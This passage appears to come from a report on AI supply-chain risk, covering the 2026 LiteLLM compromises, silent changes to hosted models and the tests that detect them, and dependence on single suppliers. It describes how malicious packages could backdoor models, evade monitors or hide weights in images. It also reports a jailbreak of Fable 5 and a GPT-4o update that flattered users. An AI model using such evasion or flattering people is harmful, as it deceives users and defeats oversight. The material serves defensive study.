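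A program may also name a model in code that nobody runs. But the search missed private projects, other model hubs and model names that programs put together while running. The 5,040 repositories are best understood as a rough count of places where a malicious model could do harm, not of victims. The absence of checks is the stronger result, because it would matter just as much if the next flagged model were truly malicious.

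### Impostors and abandoned names

A developer can also load the wrong model. Programs identify a model on Hugging Face by an account name followed by a model name, and an attacker can register an account whose name looks like a well-known one. This is called typosquatting when the attacker relies on spelling mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study, by Li, Zhao and others, of malicious Hugging Face repositories that imitate popular models.

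A developer can spell a model's name correctly and still load an impostor. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) cites a weakness that security researcher Noy reported in 2023. Attackers could register names that had once belonged to legitimate models, so programs still using the old names would load the attackers' models. Expired web domains expose datasets to the same problem.

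Version pinning should help here, because the impostor's page would not have the exact version the program specifies, so loading would fail. But few of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined seemed to pin their models.

Package names can cause similar confusion. In December 2022, an attacker compromised the nightly version of PyTorch, a test version released daily. That version depended on a package hosted on PyTorch's own site, and the attacker put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install most libraries. The installer used the PyPI package instead, so people who installed the nightly version in the usual way from 25 to 30 December could receive code that stole data from their machines.

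### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

In March 2026, attackers published malware under the name of LiteLLM, a real library that lets a program use language models from many providers through a single interface. This kind of attack is harder to guard against than a package that imitates a real one. Companies also run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server that passes on requests from all their programs, so it often holds access keys for several providers. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the library's downloads at about 3.4 million a day.

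The attack began with Trivy, a scanner made by the company Aqua that developers run to find known security weaknesses in their software. Aqua disclosed an earlier break-in to its systems on 1 March, then replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua believes an attacker could have used an old token that still worked to steal the new credentials. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into Trivy. Four days later it did the same to tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

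LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated process that tested and published their releases. The malicious scanner could read secrets stored there, including the token LiteLLM used to upload packages to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the token's exposure to Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written while the company was still investigating, says the company believed this was the cause.

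At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who read it there would have found nothing wrong. The first version hid its malware in the proxy's code. The second also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

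Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, reported the malware after it disrupted his computer. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, but Snyk says it took about three hours. LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the library before 16:00 UTC that they might be affected, which is the safer assumption.

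In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The archive contained something connected with each linked company, but that doesn't establish that the attackers got into the company's systems.

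### Why pinned versions escaped

Developers who install LiteLLM without specifying a version get the newest one, which was malicious for a short time on 24 March. Those who had pinned version 1.82.6 got the same file as the day before, because PyPI does not let anyone upload a different file under a name it has already used, so the attackers could not replace old versions. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a packaged copy of the program with everything it needs, were also safe because the image had fixed versions of its dependencies and did not use the malicious packages.

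Pinning also has to cover transitive dependencies, the packages that a project's own dependencies require. LiteLLM's developers warned that other software, such as frameworks for building AI agents, could install the library as a dependency. If the transcription company had pinned such a framework, but the framework accepted any version of LiteLLM, a fresh installation that morning could have included the malware.

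A pin also works only if nobody can change what it refers to. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a contributor's account, claims that LiteLLM had not pinned its version of Trivy. But it also describes how the attackers moved Trivy's existing version labels on GitHub to malicious code, so anyone who had pinned one of those labels would have received that code anyway. Pinning a commit hash would have been safe, because the hash identifies a version by its contents.

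### The second compromise, in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM made its release process much stricter. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed container images, a private repository for releases, and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. Even so, on 21 October that process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The cause was a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, report that colleagues soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. Early news reports suggested that the attacker had got in through a recently fixed software flaw, but LiteLLM's later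 account replaces that explanation.

An attacker used the key on 10 October. The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so the attacker could use it to change any of the company's repositories. The attacker soon obtained tokens belonging to two engineers as well.

The attacker then tried to make the release process fetch its code from a different repository, Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. This needed approval the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release, to deliver bug fixes faster. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen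 and Wang note that the attack did not depend on this temporary change, since the owner's token could also have removed the office-laptop rule.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that led to the release | A publishing token, taken through Trivy | A master key that LiteLLM published by mistake and did not cancel |
| How the malicious version reached PyPI | The attackers uploaded it directly | LiteLLM's release process built and uploaded it |
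| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time available on PyPI | About 40 minutes or three hours, depending on the source | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official public container images | Safe | Malicious for about two and a half hours |

The signature did not protect anyone in October because it was genuine. A signature can show that a file came from LiteLLM's release process, but the attacker controlled what went into that process. Pinning an earlier version still helped, since LiteLLM (2026) found that all earlier versions were safe. Anyone who used the container labels "latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious image, because LiteLLM moves these labels to new versions. The word "stable" may have led some users to think the label was fixed.

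The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Automated systems can install the same package many times, so the number of affected organisations is probably much smaller. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Removing the package could not undo the theft, so users had to replace every credential the malware might have accessed.

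Both compromises depended on credentials that should already have stopped working. Aqua replaced its credentials too slowly, and LiteLLM overlooked one. LiteLLM's users could not have found either mistake by inspecting the library.

### Library changes that weaken a model

Every additional package gives attackers another way in. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of model developer Mistral's Python library for its own service. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and doesn't install that library. But most machine learning software couldn't easily drop the majority of its dependencies. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for Transformers, including those needed only for development, compared with 14 for Requests, a popular library for communicating over the web.

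Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls one of these packages can tamper with the program's other packages instead of stealing passwords. The packages in a Python program share the same memory, and any of them can replace functions in the others, so a small package that the developer has never heard of can change how PyTorch behaves. Security tools often look for suspicious network traffic or attempts to control the operating system, and such a change involves neither.

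One example depends on how image libraries shrink pictures. Some average neighbouring pixels, while others keep only some of the pixels. If a product uses the second method, an attacker can prepare a picture that looks ordinary at full size but turns into a different picture when the product shrinks it. A developer can prevent this by choosing averaging, but a malicious package could secretly substitute the other method while the developer's code still specified averaging.

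A package could also weaken a product's defences. Some services watch for queries on which the model is nearly undecided, because people who want to copy a model often send many of them. Gao and colleagues show how to alter the function that calculates the model's confidence so that these queries look ordinary, without changing the model's answers. A package could also add a backdoor by intercepting the model's inputs and outputs. Inspecting the weights file would not reveal this backdoor, because the file would be unchanged.

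They also suggest that a package could smuggle out the weights of an image generator by hiding them in the pictures it produces. People can't see a change to the last binary digit of each colour value, and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 such digits, so it can hide about 24 kilobytes. A model with a billion weights of two bytes each would need roughly 81,000 pictures. That is a lot for one customer to request, but at a busy service the requests might go unnoticed over several months.

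These demonstrations show that the method is possible, but Gao and colleagues did not measure how much any of the changes would weaken a real product. They note that real attacks on machine learning frameworks have so far targeted the computer, not the model. The LiteLLM attacks also targeted the computer. An attacker who can change a widely used package can make money from stolen credentials immediately, so the subtler methods would probably appeal only to someone who wanted to stay hidden or was interested in one particular model.

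The projects that would have to prevent such changes seldom discuss them. Gao and colleagues used language models to search 549,635 bug reports and proposed changes from 50 popular machine learning projects for mentions of protections against attacks through dependencies. The search found them in 1.40% of PyTorch's reports and changes, 1.83% of TensorFlow's and 0.87% of Keras's. When people checked a sample of the results, about a fifth were irrelevant, so the true shares may be lower. The shares for 50 popular Linux projects were in a similar range, which suggests that machine learning developers are no more careless than others.

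Developers discussed version pinning more widely than any other protection, but they mostly wanted it to keep their results the same. PyTorch's maintainers rejected two proposals to reduce the risk of an attack by removing optional dependencies. One maintainer argued that the package was not large and that many people now used the feature that needed it.

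## How can a hosted model change without its customers knowing?

Developers who had pinned an old version of LiteLLM were safe because they kept receiving the same file. Customers of a hosted model send requests to an address instead of receiving a file, and the provider can change what runs there while the address, the contract and the customer's code stay the same. If the transcription company's speech service began to get more medicine names wrong after an update, the company might find out only when a doctor complained.

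### What a provider can change

| What changes | How it can affect answers | Does a dated model version fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training changes the model's behaviour, sometimes on unrelated tasks | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| System instructions | Text that the provider adds to each request affects the length, tone and content of answers | Not necessarily |
| Safety filters | Separate programs block or replace some requests and answers | Not necessarily |
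| Number precision | Weights stored with fewer digits take less memory but give slightly different results | Not necessarily |
| Request routing | Some requests reach servers with different settings, or a different model | No |
| Hardware and serving software | Chips and libraries round numbers differently, and some have bugs | No |

Providers make many of these changes for ordinary reasons. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions faster hardware and newly found ways around a model's safety training. It also suggests that some providers might quietly switch to lighter models at busy times. Lower precision is attractive because it saves a lot of memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

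System instructions are the easiest to change, because this only takes editing text. The same paper describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Providers often offer both an undated model name, which they can point at a newer version, and a dated name, which refers to a particular snapshot. Using the dated name is similar to pinning a software package to one version, but it gives less protection. Customers can't check a hosted model's hash, as developers can with a package, because they don't have its files. They also learn little from the date about the software, machines and filters around the weights.

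### HAPI

Researchers were recording changes in hosted models before chatbots became popular. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same standard datasets to commercial prediction services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and others at intervals between 2020 and 2022. They collected 1,761,417 predictions for six tasks, including recognising spoken commands and judging whether a review was positive. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset.

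In one test, the services had to recognise spoken digits in 2,000 recordings. IBM's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its predictions changed. An update that corrected the predictions for 12% of the recordings and introduced errors in another 8% would produce roughly these figures. A customer who checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement, even if the new errors were in the recordings that mattered most to its business.

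In the same period, the confidence scores of Microsoft's service rose by an average of 31.7 percentage points on recordings for which its prediction stayed the same, while its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. If the transcription company had a person check every passage with a confidence below 90%, fewer passages would be checked after such an update, even though the service was making more mistakes. Google's accuracy on the digits improved, but the accuracy gap between speakers with different accents widened.

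The researchers queried each service only two or three times, so they could not tell when a change happened or whether there had been several. They also could not see what the providers had altered.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the study's first version, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly, and the June version answered 2.4% correctly. Scientific American repeated these figures in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse and took the result as confirmation.

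However, all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Usually, neither did the calculation. The March version would list the possible factors and then write that none of them divided the number, without checking any.

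Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study had not shown any loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities mainly in its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which abilities the model uses for a given prompt.

In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 randomly chosen composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its score was close to the 50% it would have got by calling all of them composite. The March version scored higher, but it could recognise easy composites by writing out a few steps, and about 95% of the composites in the range used have a factor below 30, with many of them even.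 The revised result is therefore compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor found on harder numbers.

The June version of GPT-4 mostly skipped the reasoning steps the prompt asked for. Its average answer was 3.9 characters long, compared with 638.3 in March. A customer whose prompt depended on written reasoning would have lost accuracy whether or not the model still had the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes break products. The June version also tended to add text around the code it wrote, so a product that ran the whole answer as a program could fail even if the code was right.

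Both versions were dated snapshots, so customers who had chosen the March one could keep it for a while. Evidence of a model changing under a single name is rarer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one undated name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

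### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Answers can get worse even when the provider has not changed the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Customers who bought the model through other companies were much less affected, with the share peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

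Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some customers received a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. A short test could easily have missed the problem. If 0.8% of requests are affected independently of one another, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of including no affected requests.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. From 25 August, the software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, or a program written by the model might contain an obvious error.

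The third fault appeared after engineers fixed an older problem. When Claude writes, the software finds the most probable next tokens and picks one of them at random. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because two parts of the calculation used different precision and ranked different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. For certain batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong candidates. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

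Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests before each release, had engineers try the changes, and released them to a small group of users first. None of this caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores hardly moved, and the scores varied too much by chance for a small decline to stand out. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints did not point to a single cause, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

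Anthropic announced on 12 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, that it had found the causes. The first fault had begun more than five weeks earlier. In the post-mortem, Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its detailed account makes this believable for these incidents, but customers cannot independently check it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

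OpenAI had a different kind of failure in April 2025, when an updated model did what its training had rewarded. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 25 April. As well as flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models by rating their answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

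The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. That response was a poor check for flattery, since people's approval had helped cause it.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users therefore had three combinations of weights and instructions under the name GPT-4o in less than a week.

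### Changes around the model in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes this to three changes to the product around the model. The changes did not affect developers who called the models directly.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering, because long delays sometimes made the program seem frozen. The program notified users of the change, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.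 Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find it.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic released it on 16 April after it passed several weeks of internal testing. The company later ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and found a 3% drop on one test. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

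### How many cases a customer has to check

A customer can look for a decline by scoring a sample of answers from before and after a suspected change. Small declines need large samples. Suppose that 5% of the transcription company's summaries used to contain a serious error and that the rate has risen to 8%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and it will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of cases from each version is

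*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.08, this gives

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,050.

Somebody who knows the right answers would have to check about 2,100 summaries. Checking only 200 from each version would give about a 23% chance of detecting the rise. A company that repeated the test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the model didn't change.

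The company needs fewer cases if it runs the same recordings through both versions, because differences between easy and difficult visits then cancel out. If the update spoils 4% of the summaries and corrects 1%, about 430 recordings are enough. But the company must have saved the old version's answers before the update, when it had no particular reason to expect one.

### The two-sample test

Customers can check whether a model has changed without grading its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set comes from the current service and the other from a trusted source, such as a copy of an open-weight model on the customer's own machine or the same service at an earlier date.

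Let *k*(*y*, *y*′) be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the trusted source and *q* and *q*′ are two from the service, the distance between the sources is

*D* = average *k*(*p*, *p*′) + average *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*).

Suppose that two trusted answers have the same token at 30 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 34, and a trusted answer and one from the service match at 26. The distance is 30 + 34 − 2 × 26 = 12. If the sources were the same, the three averages would be equal, apart from chance differences, and the distance would be about zero.

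To judge whether a distance of 12 is too large to be chance, the customer pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates *D* for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance of 12 or more, the customer concludes that the sources differ.

The test can miss some differences because it looks at each position separately. For example, suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. They never give the same answer, but *D* is zero because each word is equally common at each position. Real changes seldom follow this pattern. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median detection rate (power) was 77.4% against lower precision and hidden watermarks. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

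In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared each service with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's, and some differed as much as if the company had substituted another model. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the research before publication.

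A larger distance did not always mean worse answers. On a programming benchmark, distance correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy. The distance test is most useful to customers for deciding when to pay people to check the answers.

### Cheaper tests

Customers need to test often to notice a change soon after it happens, so the cost of each test matters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper method for services that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities. Because of the batch effects described earlier, these vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the program compares averages over several requests.

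In tests on five open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test. The researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three involved open-weight models, for which customers might expect every provider to keep running the published weights.

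Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At temperature *T*, the odds between tokens with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ are

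e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*) to 1.

If the two tokens' scores are equal, each token appears half the time. If an update then raises one score by 0.01, at a temperature of 0.001 the odds in that token's favor become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and the other almost never appears. With an ordinary prompt, where the best token leads by a whole point, the customer would see the same answer before and after the update.

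The program finds suitable prompts by sending random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping any whose answers differ between tries. This search took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids the search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every service.

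### What a detected change means

A positive result does not show that a provider has cheated. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own temperature, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting these choices. A service can therefore differ from a customer's own copy of a model even if both use the right weights. Comparing a service with its earlier outputs avoids this problem, but cannot show whether the service was running the advertised model to begin with.

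A test that finds no substitution is not conclusive either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and answer only those with the advertised model, or use the cheaper model for just some requests. The result can also depend on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a case in which a 4-bit version of a small model secretly handled one request in ten. With one prompt, 42% of the 4-bit answers were recognisable, and about 72 requests were enough to catch the substitution. With another, the share was 6%, hardly more than the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

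Kaplan argues that anyone testing for changes in a model's behaviour should first compare two samples from the same unchanged model, to see how much they differ by chance. A tester who finds no change should also state how large a change the test could have missed. In one experiment, he fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. He used only two small models and caused the changes deliberately, so the effect may differ in commercial services. But if a customer tests a model with long reasoning and then uses it with short reasoning, perhaps because the provider has changed the default, the test results may not apply.

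## What happens when many products depend on one supplier?

If a provider stops running a hosted model, every product that calls it stops working at once. Products that share a supplier can also all make the same mistake on the same case while the service is running normally. Customers may never notice such a mistake, though they usually notice an outage within minutes.

### Outages

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to two copies of a program that keeps the service's internet addresses up to date. One copy was running slowly and put an old list of addresses into use just before the other deleted that list as outdated. This left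 DynamoDB without any addresses, and engineers had to restore them by hand.

DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but other AWS services relied on it, including the one that starts new virtual machines, and customers had trouble starting machines until the following afternoon. Machines that were already running mostly kept working. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those, although the copies lagged behind. A customer who had never chosen DynamoDB could still lose service because of it. If the transcription company's speech provider had relied on that region, the tool would have stopped working even if the company's own machines were elsewhere.

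### Retirement

Running an old model takes up chips that the provider could use for a newer one, so providers retire old models. OpenAI shut down o3-mini and o4-mini on 23 October 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI also gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December. Other companies' programs call OpenAI's models through this API, and requests for a retired model return an error. Using a dated version of a model doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI retires dated versions too.

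Fine-tuned versions of these models stop working on the same day. If the transcription company had fine-tuned one on hospital data, it would still have the data but would have to pay to fine-tune another model and repeat its testing. The replacement may also cost more. OpenAI's recommended substitute for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per input token and two and a half times as much per output token. It also rejects a setting that the old model accepted, so programs that use that setting need changes beyond the model name.

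TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December 2026 Google would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model. Customers' programs would keep running, but the answers and prices would change, and a customer who missed the notice might not realise why.

The same calendar lists OpenAI's hosted speech-to-text models, including whisper-1, for retirement on 26 February 2027. OpenAI published the weights of its Whisper models in 2022, so customers can keep using Whisper by running their own copy. Customers of the newer GPT-4o transcription models, which retire on the same day, don't have that option because OpenAI never released those models' weights.

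### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government order that arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

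The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, and said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Its customers could do nothing about the dispute. They could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover, or to another company's, but they had no advance notice to test a replacement.

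Buying Fable 5 through a different company did not help either. AWS (2026) offered two ways to use it, and Google and Microsoft also sold it, but they all provided the same model. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* quotes a notice from Vercel, which sells access to many companies' models through one gateway. Vercel had suspended Fable 5 for all users and did not know whether it would return.

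The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access through its own products resumed on 1 July, but customers of the cloud companies waited longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need their own controls wherever their systems automatically send requests to an export-controlled model, since foreign employees could be using it indirectly. To add those controls, a company would first need a record of which of its products called the model.

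### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A supplier can also refuse to serve a particular customer. Cursor, a programming tool, lets users choose among models from several companies. In August 2026, SpaceX, which also owns the model developer xAI, completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with OpenAI.

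Cursor had little power to prevent this. Shah and Kalia report that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

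Cursor's users had more choices than Fable 5's customers did. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could install OpenAI's own programming extension, switch to another company's model, or connect a personal OpenAI account and pay OpenAI directly. The personal account would work for chat and for agents in the editor, but not for autocompletion or cloud agents. Meanwhile, OpenAI would not add new models to Cursor.

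*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI granted a temporary extension instead of cutting off access on 12 November, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept the existing models and gained access to the GPT-6 family. Neither company disclosed the price. Users who had already moved their work elsewhere could not have known in August that the cutoff would not happen.

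### Failing on the same cases

Products that share a component can fail together because of it, which is called correlated failure. In an outage, they fail at the same time. They can also fail on the same cases while every service is running, which is harder to see because each product's error rate looks normal.

Suppose three transcription tools each get the medicine wrong in 5% of visits. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in

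0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125% of visits, which is one in 8,000. If all the errors come from one speech service that the three tools share, all three are wrong in 5% of visits, or one in 20. A customer who tested the tools separately would measure 5% in both situations.

Most products have some components of their own, but this reduces joint failures less than one might expect. Suppose the shared service causes an error in 3% of visits, and each tool's own software causes an error in about 2% of the rest. Each tool is still wrong in about 5% of visits, and all three are wrong together in slightly over 3%. Almost all of these joint failures come from the shared service, because the tools' own errors hardly ever coincide.

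Correlated errors matter most to people who rely on a second product to make up for the first one's mistakes. A clinic that uses only one transcription tool has the same error rate whether or not other tools make the same mistakes. But if a patient sees two doctors who use different tools, or a hospital checks one tool's transcripts against another's, the second tool is much less useful when both depend on the same speech service.

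### How a better algorithm can lower welfare

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, with a model in which two firms hire from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's recruiters, or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms then choose one after the other, in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant still available.

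For example, suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters rank them correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they put the best applicant last and move the other two up. The algorithm makes the same mistake 5% of the time. If both firms use recruiters, the best applicant goes unhired only when both sets of recruiters are wrong, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both use the algorithm, each mistake affects both firms, so the best applicant goes unhired 5% of the time.

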